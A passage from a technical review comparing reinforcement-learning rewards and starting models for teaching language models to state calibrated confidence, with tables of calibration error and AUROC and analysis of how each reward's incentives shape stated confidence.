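| Method | Maths, ordinary start | Maths, CalibSFT first | Other tasks, ordinary start | Other tasks, CalibSFT first |
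|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

On tasks other than maths, every method did better with CalibSFT than any method did without it. The choice of reward also mattered much less after CalibSFT, with errors ranging only from 0.173 to 0.189. On maths, a good reward could make up for the lack of CalibSFT. DCPO without CalibSFT had a lower error than three of the other methods had with it.

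*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) changes the reward but not the model's starting confidence. The model outputs one confidence, r, in its reasoning and another, q, in its answer. RL-ARC subtracts 0.4 × (q − r)² from the RLCR reward when the answer is right and 0.15 × r² when it is wrong. When the base version of Qwen2.5 7B was trained on maths, this change lowered calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54.

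Under the new reward, a model no longer earns the most on average by stating its true confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states about 57% confidence in the answer and 46% in the reasoning. This slight incentive to understate confidence could lower the calibration error of a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes.

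Lee and Lee also shuffled the model's stated confidences at random among its answers, which removes any link between an answer and its confidence but keeps the overall distribution. Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still far below the 0.50 of the model trained with a correctness reward. They point out that the unshuffled confidences were better, so the improvement didn't come only from a flatter distribution. But most of the reduction in calibration error remained after the shuffle and therefore came from a lower overall level of confidence.

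Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, worked on agents that can search for information. RLCR gives the same reward, 0, to a right answer and a wrong one if the model states 0% confidence for both. They wanted right answers always to earn more, so their reward is

1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer

−β₂ × q² for a wrong answer

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so a model has no reason to fail on purpose. But stating its true chance of being right earns the most on average only if β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 75%. Xuan and colleagues report that rewarding calibration reduced calibration error by up to 68%.

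They chose post-trained starting models partly because such models state their confidence more reliably when asked. But those models also started with high confidence. Before any training with tools, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct's stated confidence in its wrong answers averaged 86% to 97%, depending on the dataset. Tan and colleagues also used post-trained models, and neither group varied the starting confidence. These studies can therefore show that one reward is better than another at a given starting confidence, but not that a better reward makes starting confidence unimportant.

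### Starting from a base model

Two studies, one by Damani and colleagues and the other by Lee and Lee, each applied RLCR to one true base model and to other models. Neither paper specifies the version of Qwen3 8B, but that name normally refers to the post-trained release. The table shows the results after training. The familiar task is HotpotQA in the first study and maths in the second.

| Study | Starting model | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
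|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, post-trained | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3 8B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

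The base model did best on the familiar task in the first study, but in the second it had the worst discrimination on both kinds of task. The models differ in size, family and ability, so the table can't isolate the effect of starting from a base model. It does show that a lower starting calibration error doesn't guarantee a lower final one. Of the first three models, Qwen3 8B had the lowest error on HotpotQA before training, 0.34, and the highest afterwards.

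The base model in Damani and colleagues' study also seems to have started with a narrow, high range of confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 40% and its calibration error was 0.53. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 93%, so at most about 15% of its answers could have had a confidence of 50% or less. After RLCR, the model nevertheless used the full range of confidence.

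The training set may explain how the model moved beyond its narrow initial range of confidence. A third of the questions came without any of the relevant paragraphs, so many of the answers must have had a very low chance of being right. If that chance is 5%, stating 95% instead of 5% lowers the expected reward by 0.81, nearly seven times the difference in the 60% example. Damani and colleagues also sampled 32 replies per question. With that many replies, a confidence value that the model states 2% of the time has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 15% for eight replies. If this is right, harder questions and more samples could partly make up for a narrow prior.

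One of their experiments changed the starting point but kept the same base model and reward. Before RLCR on maths, they finetuned Qwen2.5 7B on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by DeepSeek-R1's analysis of possible errors. The examples contained no confidence values. With this extra stage, AUROC on maths after RLCR was 0.78 rather than 0.67, and calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.18 rather than 0.25.

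This is direct evidence that preparation can affect the calibration a base model reaches under the same reward. But the examples taught the model to examine its answers, not to use probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a wider spread of confidence was responsible. The preparation also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 51% to 44%, mainly because the model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this brought accuracy back to 50%, but calibration error rose slightly, to 0.21.

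Another experiment suggests that training a model for correctness first can make calibration harder to learn afterwards. Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained for correctness on HotpotQA and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, not its answers. Accuracy stayed at 62%, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they rewarded correctness and calibration together from the start. They suggest that the earlier training had made the model's outputs less varied. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the two runs differed in their reward as well as their starting point.
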